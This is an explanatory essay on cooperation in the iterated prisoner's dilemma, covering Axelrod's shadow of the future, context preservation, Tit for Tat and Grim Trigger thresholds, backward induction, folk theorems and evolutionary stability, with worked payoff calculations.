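# The Shadow of the Future and Persistent Interaction as Sources of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

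## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's two claims

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players meet repeatedly and each time choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In any single meeting a player scores more by defecting, but two players who both defect score less than two who both cooperate. Social scientists and biologists use the game to study how cooperation can arise between self-interested parties when no authority enforces agreements. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1984 that such parties can cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. Between 1999 and 2002, Axelrod and his University of Michigan colleagues Michael Cohen and Rick Riolo also argued that a lasting pattern of who meets whom can sustain cooperation in a whole population, even when each game is short. Both arguments attribute cooperation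 to continuity, but through different mechanisms, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name. In it, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

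### A single round

The usual numbers come from Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). Other values work as long as T > R > P > S.

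If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns none. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the partner does. Since the partner can reason the same way, both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Game theorists usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which matters once the game repeats. Without it, two players might do best by taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard payoffs, a player who takes turns gets 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 points per round from steady cooperation.

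Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone goes from 3 points to 5. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and this one gives each player 1 point when mutual cooperation would give each 3.

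### Many rounds

Repetition changes the problem because a player can now make today's move depend on what the partner did before. A strategy, in a repeated game, is a complete rule that fixes a move for every possible history of play. Three of them recur throughout the literature:

- **Tit for Tat** cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the partner's last move.
- **Grim Trigger** cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for ever.
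- **Always Defect** defects in every round, whatever the partner does.

Here are the first four rounds between a Tit for Tat player and an Always Defect player.

| Round | Tit for Tat | Always Defect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

The defector wins by 8 points to 3, entirely because of the first round. But two Tit for Tat players would have earned 12 points each over the same four rounds, and two Always Defect players only 4 each. Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner. Its users do well by having many profitable partnerships and losing little in the bad ones.

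If both players know which round is the last, this advantage is fragile. Nothing follows the last round, so both should defect in it. Then nothing they do in the second-to-last round can affect the last one, so they should defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod therefore assumed that players cannot tell when their dealings will end.

Axelrod used a single number, w, for the value players place on the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 because the pair may never meet again, if someone moves away, changes jobs, dies or goes bankrupt, and because people tend to prefer a gain now to the same gain later. If the chance of another meeting is 95 percent, and a player values a point in the next round at 95 percent of a point today, w is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. More frequent meetings raise w because it compares consecutive rounds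 rather than consecutive years.

A steady score of 1 point a round is then worth 1 + w + w² + w³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 that is 10 points, and the 3 points a round from mutual cooperation are worth 30. At w = 0.5 the totals are only 2 and 6.

One can use this sum to check whether a pair of Tit for Tat players is in equilibrium. When w = 0.9 and the partner plays Tit for Tat, cooperating throughout is worth 30 points. Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, which is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10, or 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 26.3. Axelrod proved that if neither of these two strategies does better than cooperating throughout, no other strategy does, so the pair is in equilibrium. It no longer is once w falls below a threshold set by the payoffs, which is two thirds in this case.

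A pair of Grim Trigger players is also in equilibrium at w = 0.9, since one defection forfeits every later reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash had already described Grim Trigger in written comments on Flood and Dresher's work, and had noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. Repetition adds these cooperative equilibria without removing the uncooperative one, since two Always Defect players are in equilibrium at any value of w. At w = 0.9, one who switches to Tit for Tat loses the first round and gets 9 points instead of 10.

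### Where the idea came from, and the tournaments

Others had proposed repetition as a remedy before Axelrod. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed it in 1957, Martin Shubik analysed it with discounted payoffs in 1970, Robert Trivers brought reciprocity into evolutionary biology in 1971, and Michael Taylor studied cooperation without enforcement in 1976. Axelrod then ran computer tournaments in which many strategies played one another, and the simplest one won.

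For the first tournament, game theorists from five disciplines submitted 14 programs. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, came first with an average of 504 points a game; two players who always cooperate would get 600 each. The eight best programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod then published the results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 from six countries, and Tit for Tat won again. Each round in this tournament had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end.

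Grim Trigger did badly in the tournaments. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) reports that it placed seventh of 14 in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, the worst result of any nice entry in that round. Some programs defected occasionally to test whether the other player would retaliate. Tit for Tat punished them once and went back to cooperating, whereas Grim Trigger locked both sides into defection for the rest of the game. A threat of endless punishment deters only players who know about it beforehand, and the tournament players had no way of knowing.

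Tit for Tat's victories do not make it the best way to play. Axelrod found three other rules that would have won the first tournament, including a more lenient version that defects only after two defections in a row. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored that tournament under a different format, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.) Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, Tit for Tat won 11 percent of the time, well behind two rivals at 30 and 25 percent, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent. At least among these 15 programs, the evidence for not defecting first is much stronger than the evidence for Tit for Tat in particular.

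### Change without calculation

The argument so far has relied on players who can work out which strategies score well, but Axelrod did not think it had to. People try things and keep what works, imitate someone who is doing better, or lose their position to someone with a more successful approach. Any of these will make high-scoring strategies more common over time, even if nobody understands why they score highly.

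Suppose that w is 0.9, that players meet at random, and that one in ten uses Tit for Tat while the rest always defect. A Tit for Tat player gets 30 points with another Tit for Tat player and 9 with a defector, an average of 11.1. A defector gets 14 points with a Tit for Tat player and 10 with another defector, an average of 10.4. Players who copy the better scorers will therefore gradually switch to Tit for Tat, and its lead will grow as its users meet one another more often. But if only one player in fifty uses Tit for Tat, the averages are about 9.4 for Tit for Tat and 10.1 for defection, and players will copy the defectors until Tit for Tat disappears. The two strategies score equally when one player in 17, or just under 6 percent, uses Tit for Tat.

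Even when cooperators are rare, they can spread if they meet each other more often than they would by chance, which researchers now call assortment. Axelrod calculated that a handful of Tit for Tat players in a large population of defectors will outscore the defectors as long as about 5 percent of the Tit for Tat players' interactions are with each other.

Axelrod also applied copying to the programs in the second tournament. Each program's share of the next generation was proportional to its present share and its score. Harrington, the only program in the top 15 that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. The weaker programs then died out, and Harrington was gone by the thousandth generation. By then Tit for Tat was the most common program and was still growing the fastest.

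### The two claims

Axelrod's 1984 claim is that, between two players, cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and last "provided the shadow of the future is long enough" (Axelrod, 1992, *Citation Classic Commentary*). The shadow of the future is the influence of expected later rounds with the same partner on what a player does now, and w measures its length. The players must recognise each other and remember what happened between them, so that a player who defects today loses the partner's cooperation tomorrow. If tomorrow is likely enough and matters enough, defecting is not worth it.

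Axelrod's best-known illustration is the trench warfare of the First World War. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and between major attacks they often held their fire as long as the other side did. A British officer who took over one sector from the French learned that the French never fired first but answered each shot with two. In a war of movement, a unit would have met a different enemy in each engagement and gained nothing by holding its fire.

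The later claim is about a population. The earlier argument assumes that the same two parties keep meeting and do not change their strategies. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001), in *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes*, start from cases that this argument does not cover well. Traders in securities pits maintain trustworthy practices while changing their strategies rapidly, and universities and legislatures keep their norms for generations while their members come and go. Cohen and his colleagues explain such cases by context preservation, which means that who interacts with whom stays the same while the strategies change. They tested this explanation in simulations where games lasted only four rounds. After each set of games, each player copied its best-scoring partner if that partner had scored higher.

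The scores from the four-round game give a simplified picture of why this could work. A defector takes 8 points from a Tit for Tat partner, who gets 3 and switches to defection. If the two stay partners, they then get only 4 points each, because the defector no longer has a cooperator to exploit. Two Tit for Tat partners get 12 each, and a neighbour who copies one of them and remains a partner can share in those gains. If partners change after every game, the defector moves on to a new victim, while the cooperator's imitators end up playing strangers.

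Cohen and colleagues call this effect the "shadow of the adaptive future" to distinguish it from the older idea. It needs no foresight, and their simulated players have no expectations about the future. Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen add in *Beyond Geography* (2002) that the partners need not live in a neighbourhood where everyone knows everyone else. Random links supported cooperation just as well, as long as they lasted.

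Each mechanism can operate without the other. Two firms alone in a market may cooperate because they fear losing future business, even though they have no one to imitate. Imitators may come to cooperate without considering the next round. An experimenter can also vary the mechanisms separately. Making each game longer increases the shadow of the future, even if players get a new partner for every game. Shuffling partners between games of unchanged length leaves players' prospects within each game the same, but separates successful cooperators from the players who copied them.

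The main objection to both claims is that people also choose and leave their partners. Axelrod's 1984 model excludes this freedom by assumption, but being able to choose and leave partners may matter more for cooperation than continued interaction does.

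## How likely must another meeting be?

Two players can keep cooperating if the gain from defecting today is worth no more than the later loss. The probability of another meeting, w, must be large enough to meet this condition, and the threshold depends on the payoffs and on how the partner punishes defection. Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat punish differently, so their thresholds can differ.

### The two thresholds

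Suppose the partner plays Grim Trigger. Cooperating throughout earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − w). A player who defects gets T once. The partner never cooperates again, so the player can do no better afterwards than to defect as well and collect P. Defecting is therefore worth T + wP/(1 − w), and cooperation is stable if

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ T − wT + wP, which rearranges to

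w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in every later round, and at w = 0.5 all the later rounds together are worth as much as the present one. Waiting to defect does not change the threshold, because as long as both players have cooperated, they face the same choice with the same expected payoffs in round 20 as in round 1.

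Against Tit for Tat, a defector has a second option. Continuing to defect earns T once and then P, as before, and gives the same threshold of 0.5. But the defector can also cooperate in the next round, accept the sucker's payoff, and find the partner cooperating again in the round after that. Someone who does this repeatedly alternates between T and S, which is worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Steady cooperation is at least as good if

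R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w² gives R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS, and so

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

This is 2/3 with the standard payoffs: the player gains 2 points now and gives up 3 in the next round.

Tit for Tat responds only to the last move, so its partner always faces either a cooperation or a defection. The partner's best plan is a fixed choice for each case. Such plans can produce only steady cooperation, steady defection or alternation, so no other pattern needs checking. Axelrod (1981), in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, used this reasoning to prove that when everyone else plays Tit for Tat, a player can do better with another strategy if and only if w is below the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

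The table shows what each way of playing is worth against a Tit for Tat partner.

| w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Axelrod's book gives 6.2 for alternation at w = 0.3. The formula gives 5.5, but the order is the same with either figure. At w = 0.6, Grim Trigger would keep the partner cooperating, since the partner would earn 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by defecting, but Tit for Tat would not.

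If players value later points as much as present ones, w is simply the chance of another round, and the expected number of rounds, including the present one, is 1/(1 − w). The thresholds then correspond to short relationships, averaging two rounds for Grim Trigger and three for Tit for Tat. In Axelrod's second tournament, w was 0.99654, for an expected length of 289 rounds, so its results are weak evidence about play near the thresholds.

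The payoffs matter as much as w does. If the temptation payoff drops from 5 to 4, both thresholds fall to one third. Laws and contracts can therefore support cooperation even when their penalties are too small to make defection unprofitable in a single round.

### Why Grim Trigger sets the minimum

Two players who follow the same non-random rule always make the same move. In the first round where they cooperate, either could instead defect for 5 points and keep defecting afterwards. That guarantees at least 1 point a round from then on, because no punishment can hold a player who always defects below P. Following the rule earns at most 3 points a round. The same comparison gave 0.5 for Grim Trigger, so no such rule can sustain cooperation at a lower w.

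The minimum applies to players who cooperate at the same time. Two players could instead take turns exploiting each other, with both defecting forever if either misses a turn. With the standard payoffs, this is an equilibrium when w is at least 0.25. Each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and they need a way to decide who goes first.

Grim Trigger is useful for finding the minimum probability, but Axelrod thought it a poor strategy. It did badly in both tournaments and cannot recover from errors. A player who mistakes one cooperative move for a defection will never cooperate again, and both players score lower as a result. Tit for Tat needs a higher probability of another meeting because it forgives, but forgiving also lets a partnership recover.

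### Patience, survival and the time between meetings

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the mathematics is nearly the same whether w is low because players are impatient or because the relationship may end. Both the impatience and the chance of ending usually depend on how long it is until the next round.

In Axelrod's example, players value a payoff two years from now at half of what it is worth today. If they meet every two years, w is 0.5. If they meet every year, w is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the relationship ends within two years, a point two years away is worth only a quarter of a point today. The next table gives w with and without that chance.

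| Time between meetings | Patience only | Patience and a 50 percent risk of ending |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One year | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Six months | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| One month | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A pair who meet once a year and whose relationship might end give the next meeting a weight of 0.50, which is too low for Tit for Tat. They could reach two thirds by meeting about every seven months, or by still meeting once a year but raising the chance that the relationship lasts two years from 50 to about 89 percent. More patience would help just as much as more security. Meeting more often helps only if the risk of a break-up comes with time, because if each meeting carries its own risk, more meetings also bring more chances for the relationship to end.

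The chance of doing business again can fall quickly. Axelrod quotes the writer Martin Mayer on manufacturers close to bankruptcy, whose best customers begin to refuse payment and complain of defects or late delivery. They do this because they no longer expect to need the supplier. Such firms have to sell their unpaid invoices at a large discount. In the US Congress, the chance of meeting again rose. Turnover at each election fell from about 40 percent in the first forty years of the republic to 20 percent or less by the 1970s. If departures are independent, the chance that two given members both return rose from about 36 percent to at least 64 percent.

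Axelrod advises anyone who wants to promote cooperation to make interactions more durable and more frequent, which follows from this arithmetic. A wedding makes a relationship more durable by publicly committing the couple to it. People meet each partner more often when they have fewer partners, as when an organisation groups those who work on related tasks. Negotiators can also make meetings more frequent by dividing a large exchange into small steps. Henry Kissinger arranged Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war in stages, each matched by Egyptian moves towards normal relations, and businesses ask for payment in phases as they deliver a large order. Cheating at any one stage then gains little compared with the value of the remaining stages.

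The same measures help firms that want to fix prices. Axelrod points out that someone trying to prevent collusion should make the firms' dealings with one another rarer and less predictable.

### When the players know which round is last

An average of three rounds can support cooperation between Tit for Tat players, but according to the standard argument, a game of exactly three rounds cannot. Nor can one of exactly a thousand. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, because it starts from the last round and works towards the first. It needs four premises:

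1. Both players know how many rounds there will be.
2. Each player cares only about their own total and, in every round, chooses the move that leads to the highest one.
3. Each knows that the other does so, knows that the other knows this, and so on.
4. Neither player gives up these beliefs, whatever the other has done so far.

In round 10 of a ten-round game, there are no later rounds to consider, so the first two premises are enough to make both players defect. For both to defect in round 9, each must also know that the other will defect in round 10 regardless. In round 8, each must know that the other knows this. The chain of knowledge gets one step longer with each earlier round and has nine steps by round 1. If every step holds, both players defect ten times and finish with 10 points each, instead of the 30 they would each get by always cooperating.

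The fourth premise is especially hard to accept. Even if two players have cooperated for eight rounds, which the argument rules out, each must still be certain that the other will defect in round 9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers have concluded that the premises undermine themselves, because a player who cooperates at the start can make the other doubt them, and both may then do better than two players who follow the argument.

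When the ending is uncertain, as Axelrod assumed, and w stays the same from round to round, no round is certain to be the last, so the induction cannot start. Gregory Kavka objected in 1983 that a known upper limit is enough to start it. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure they will never complete a trillion transactions. If they did reach the trillionth, both would defect, so they would also defect in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Neal Becker and Ann Cudd added that the argument does not even need a limit. If both players know that the chance of continuing will fall too low to sustain cooperation after a certain round and stay there, they can expect defection from that round on and reason backwards from it.

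The conclusions of these objections follow from their premises, but the premises assume that the players know a great deal. The shopkeeper and the customer would have to work out the exact day on which their future stops being worth protecting, and each would have to know that the other had arrived at the same day. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from the assumption that the number of rounds is common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

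Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the known ending and relaxed the third premise. In their model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the partner can only play Tit for Tat. If the partner defects after the player cooperates, the player learns that this is not so, and both defect for the rest of the game. To avoid this, a calculating partner acts like a Tit for Tat player until the end is near.

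The doubtful player also has a reason to cooperate. Suppose 100 rounds remain and there is a 10 percent chance that the partner is truly playing Tit for Tat. The player could cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. This earns 300 points with a Tit for Tat partner and at least 99 with a calculating one, who at worst defects immediately, so the average is at least 119. Defecting from now on earns at most 104 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. The player loses little by being exploited because it happens only once, while the possible gain from cooperating grows with the number of rounds. With fewer than 25 rounds left, the guaranteed average from cooperating falls below the most that defecting could earn.

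Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs and a 10 percent doubt, and leaving aside equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on, their formula confines defection to about the last 63 rounds, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. They describe this limit as loose. Even when both players know that neither is committed to Tit for Tat, cooperation can last if one of them is unsure that the other knows it.

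The kind of doubt matters. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who suspect that their partner prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting someone. Both players must have this suspicion for cooperation to be possible, and even then it is not assured. Andreoni and Miller tested the Tit for Tat version in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

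Two other replies relax the second premise. In a 100-round game with a Tit for Tat partner, a player who defects only in the last round gets 302 points instead of 300. Someone who does not care about a difference of less than 1 percent has no reason to start the unravelling. Players with limited memory may be unable to count the rounds, and so cannot time a late defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Nash anticipated both these replies and the earlier one about doubt in half a page of comments on the first experiment.

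Cooperation can also unravel among players who copy successful strategies without this reasoning. In a population of Tit for Tat players, someone who defects only in the last round scores slightly more than the rest, so others copy that strategy. Once it is common, someone who defects in the last two rounds does better still. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran simulations of this kind in which defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could last a long time first. Nachbar attributed cooperation's greater success in Axelrod's simulation to its limited set of strategies, which left out the equilibrium where everyone defects.

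### What the thresholds take for granted

The thresholds of 0.5 and 2/3 apply to the probability that the same two players meet again. A trader who is certain to trade tomorrow, but with a stranger, has a w of zero with today's partner. Axelrod assumed that players know nothing about each other except what has happened between them, so a defector's next partner cannot know about the defection.

The partner must also notice the defection. If a defector can collect the temptation payoff for k rounds before a Grim Trigger partner finds out, w^k must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to hold. This raises the threshold for w to 0.71 if the defection stays hidden for two rounds and to 0.87 if it stays hidden for five. Axelrod's example is the proposed ban on all nuclear tests, which governments could not agree on for years because they had trouble telling underground explosions from earthquakes.

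Defection must then be punished. Axelrod proved that a strategy that never defects first is stable only if it has some chance of retaliating against the other player's first defection. Tit for Two Tats, the lenient rule that would have won the first tournament, fails this test at any w, because a partner who defects in every other round alternately earns 5 and 3 points and is never punished. A threat also works better if carrying it out is in the punisher's interest. This is true of Grim Trigger, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. It is not always true of Tit for Tat. Suppose that w is 0.9 and one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting and the retaliator earns 26.3 points, whereas ignoring the mistake would earn 30.

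Finally, the defector must be unable to leave for a new partner. Axelrod retells an account of families who spent every winter in the same Californian town. They left part of their doctors' bills unpaid but promptly paid their fines for breaking the garbage rules. The town had many doctors but only one garbage service. Someone who can always find a new cooperator earns 5 points a round by defecting and moving on, which is better than staying for 3 points a round whatever the value of w.

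## Why a long future does not guarantee cooperation

When w is above the thresholds of 0.5 for Grim Trigger and 2/3 for Tit for Tat, two players who expect each other to use either strategy have good reason to cooperate. But if each expects the other to defect in every round, each has good reason to defect, however long they expect to go on meeting. A high w makes cooperation possible but does not determine what the players expect of each other. Cooperation also has to survive new strategies and mistakes, and players who could cooperate in several ways have to choose one.

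### Many equilibria

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published a proof. If players care enough about the future, any pattern of play that gives each of them an average payoff above P can be an equilibrium. The players can sustain the pattern by threatening permanent defection against anyone who departs from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is an equilibrium for every possible frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always.

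Suppose two players cooperate in every tenth round and defect in the other nine, and both will defect for good if either fails to cooperate when due. Each averages 1.2 points a round. A player who defects in a cooperative round gains 2 points at once but loses 2 points in every tenth round afterwards, so defecting brings no net gain if w¹⁰ is at least 0.5, which requires w of at least about 0.93. At w = 0.6, this arrangement is not an equilibrium, but Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation in every round. At w = 0.95, both are equilibria, so the longer future has only added a worse one.

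The pattern can also be unequal. One player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third. The first averages 2 points a round and the second about 3.7. If w is high enough, the exploited player will accept this, since refusing would lead to permanent mutual defection and only 1 point a round.

Theorists sometimes also require subgame perfection, which means that carrying out a threat must always be in the punisher's own interest. Tit for Tat generally fails this test. The requirement does little to narrow the range of equilibrium outcomes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a similar folk theorem holds for subgame perfect equilibria.

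Always Defect is also an equilibrium at every w, as Axelrod proved for all payoffs that make the game a prisoner's dilemma. At w = 0.99, a player who switches to Tit for Tat against a partner who always defects scores 99 points instead of 100. This one-point loss is relatively smaller in a longer relationship, but it never becomes a gain because the partner never cooperates.

### Getting cooperation started

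Axelrod's finding that a small group of Tit for Tat players can outscore a population of defectors comes from a short calculation. Suppose w is 0.9 and the Tit for Tat players play a share p of their games with each other. Each of those games is worth 30 points to each player, and each game with a defector is worth 9, so they average 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p. The defectors are so numerous that they almost always meet each other, and they average 10. The Tit for Tat players therefore score higher if p is more than 1/21, which is just under 5 percent.

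Axelrod gives the example of a business school teacher who teaches students to cooperate with other firms at first and then reciprocate. If the graduates' firms do about 5 percent of their business with one another, they benefit from this strategy even when all other firms cheat.

This argument assumes that players do not meet at random. If newcomers make up one in a thousand of the population, random matching would pair a newcomer with another newcomer in only one game in a thousand, and they need to meet about 48 times as often. With random matching, p is the newcomers' share of the population, and it must exceed 1/17 instead of 1/21 because defectors also score more as Tit for Tat players become more common. In a population of a million, twenty people with close ties could meet the 1/21 condition by dealing mostly with each other. If everyone met at random, it would take almost 59,000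 people to reach 1/17.

The next table gives both requirements for other values of w, assuming that everyone plays either Tit for Tat or Always Defect.

| w | Share of games that a rare group must play with its own members | Share of the population needed with random matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.50% | 0.51% |

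A longer future makes cooperation easier to start, but some cooperators still have to meet each other, and a high w does not make those meetings more likely. Axelrod also proved that no strategy can invade a population of defectors with a smaller share of its interactions among its own members (p) than Tit for Tat needs. This is because a player has to risk the sucker's payoff at least once to discover whether a partner will cooperate, and Tit for Tat risks it only once against a constant defector.

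Defectors cannot invade Tit for Tat by arriving in a cluster. At w = 0.9, they would get 14 points against each Tit for Tat player and 10 against each other, while Tit for Tat players would get 30 against one another. Axelrod proved more generally that if a single newcomer cannot outscore the users of a nice strategy, no cluster of newcomers can either. He called this a "surprising and very pleasant asymmetry".

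Players who calculate instead of copying face a similar problem, because they have to guess what the partner will do. Suppose a player must choose between Grim Trigger and Always Defect, and thinks the partner is equally likely to have chosen either. Cooperation is risk dominant if Grim Trigger has the higher expected value in this situation. Grim Trigger is worth 3/(1 − w) against itself and w/(1 − w) against Always Defect. Always Defect is worth 5 + w/(1 − w) against Grim Trigger and 1/(1 − w) against itself. Since the two possibilities are equally likely, one can compare the sums:

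3/(1 − w) + w/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w) + 1/(1 − w).

The term w/(1 − w) cancels. Multiplying the rest by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + 1, so w ≥ 0.6. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

Between w = 0.5 and w = 0.6, then, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player needs better than even confidence in the partner to try it. The required confidence is 69 percent at w = 0.55 and only 6 percent at w = 0.9. It also depends on the sucker's payoff, S, which has no effect on the Grim Trigger threshold of 0.5 because that threshold compares only T, R and P. If S fell from 0 to −3, the point at which cooperation becomes risk dominant would rise from w = 0.6 to w = 0.75. Experimenters use risk dominance to predict when people will cooperate, but the test assumes an even chance that the partner will cooperate. Players who are certain that their partners will defect should defect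 even at w = 0.99.

### What "stable" means

Axelrod's asymmetry suggests that cooperation is safe once established, but that depends on what "stable" means. Axelrod called a strategy collectively stable if no newcomer can score more against its users than they score against one another, or equivalently, if two users of the strategy are in equilibrium. This definition rules out newcomers who score higher, but not those who score the same. At w = 0.9, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points from each Tit for Tat player, the same as Tit for Tat players get from one another, so players who copy higher-scoring strategies have no reason to stop always cooperating.

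*Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* (Kuhn, 2019) presents Axelrod's test alongside a stricter one used by the biologist John Maynard Smith. Under the stricter test, if a newcomer scores as well against the established players as they score against one another, the established players must score more against the newcomer than newcomers score against one another. A strategy that passes pushes out small groups of imitators as well as inferior rivals. Tit for Tat fails because when Tit for Tat players mix with unconditional cooperators, everyone gets 30 points in every pairing.

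Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily unstable. They concluded that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves.

Tit for Tat can lose ground if a few players use Tit for Two Tats and a few others use Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Tit for Tat answers the opening defection, so the two players take turns defecting, and at w = 0.9 Tit for Tat scores 23.7 points. Tit for Two Tats ignores the opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second round and it scores 27 points. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats each score 30 points against themselves and each other. As long as some players use Suspicious Tit for Tat, Tit for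 Two Tats scores higher than Tit for Tat and can gradually replace it.

Other fixed rules can have similar trouble. A rule has to specify a response to moves that its own users never make against one another. A second rule can differ from the first only in its response to one such move, and a third can make that move and reward the second rule's response more than the first's. A high w makes this instability possible because it gives enough weight to the later rounds in which the reward comes. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) points out, in discussing Boyd and Lorberbaum's result, that the instability requires two different new strategies at once.

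Cooperation can continue after a strategy disappears. A population that moves from Tit for Tat to Tit for Two Tats still cooperates, though it becomes easier to exploit. But according to *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a series of later proofs confirmed that no strategy is evolutionarily stable in long-term relationships, so it is unclear which strategies can remain common.

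The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak defended cooperative strategies in articles published in 1995 and 1997. They required only that an established strategy survive a small invasion, even if it cannot eliminate the invaders. Many strategies meet this standard, including Always Defect, but they differ in how large a share of the population they need to hold their position. Bendor and Swistak found that strategies which are nice and retaliate need the smallest share, while those that never cooperate need the largest.

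With the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, Always Defect must hold more than 16/17 of the population, or 94 percent, to keep Tit for Tat from spreading. Tit for Tat needs only 6 percent to hold out against Always Defect, but other opponents can be harder to resist. Suppose newcomers all defect in the first round as a signal, cooperate from then on with anyone who did the same, and defect forever against everyone else. They score 28 points against each other and 14 against a Tit for Tat player, who scores 9. Tit for Tat then needs about 54 percent of the population. At w = 0.99 the share it needs falls to about 50 percent, while the share Always Defect needs rises to 99.5 percent. A longer future does favour cooperation in the sense that it makes established defection much easier to upset.

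In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak (2001) extended the argument to social norms. They proved that efficient norms are more stable than inefficient ones, although a group can still remain in a bad equilibrium. They also found that if players punish only what a partner has done to them, no strategy is stable at every speed at which people might adjust their behaviour. Stability at every speed requires players to punish people for how they treated others as well.

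### Indirect invasion

A strategy that survives every small invasion can still fail if small changes accumulate. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. Cooperation depends on a threat of punishment, but when everyone cooperates, nobody carries it out. A player who has lost the ability to punish therefore scores the same as everyone else. Such players may become common by chance, and a defector can then exploit them. Researchers call this an indirect invasion, because the harmless variant has to spread before the harmful one can.

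Suppose that w is 0.9 and that a population of Tit for Tat players gradually fills with unconditional cooperators. A defector gets 14 points from a Tit for Tat player but 50 from an unconditional cooperator, who never retaliates. The other players average 30. A lone defector averages more than 30 once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population. In general, this threshold is 1 − 1/(2w), which stays below one half however high w is, so defectors can gain even in the longest relationships if half of their partners never retaliate.

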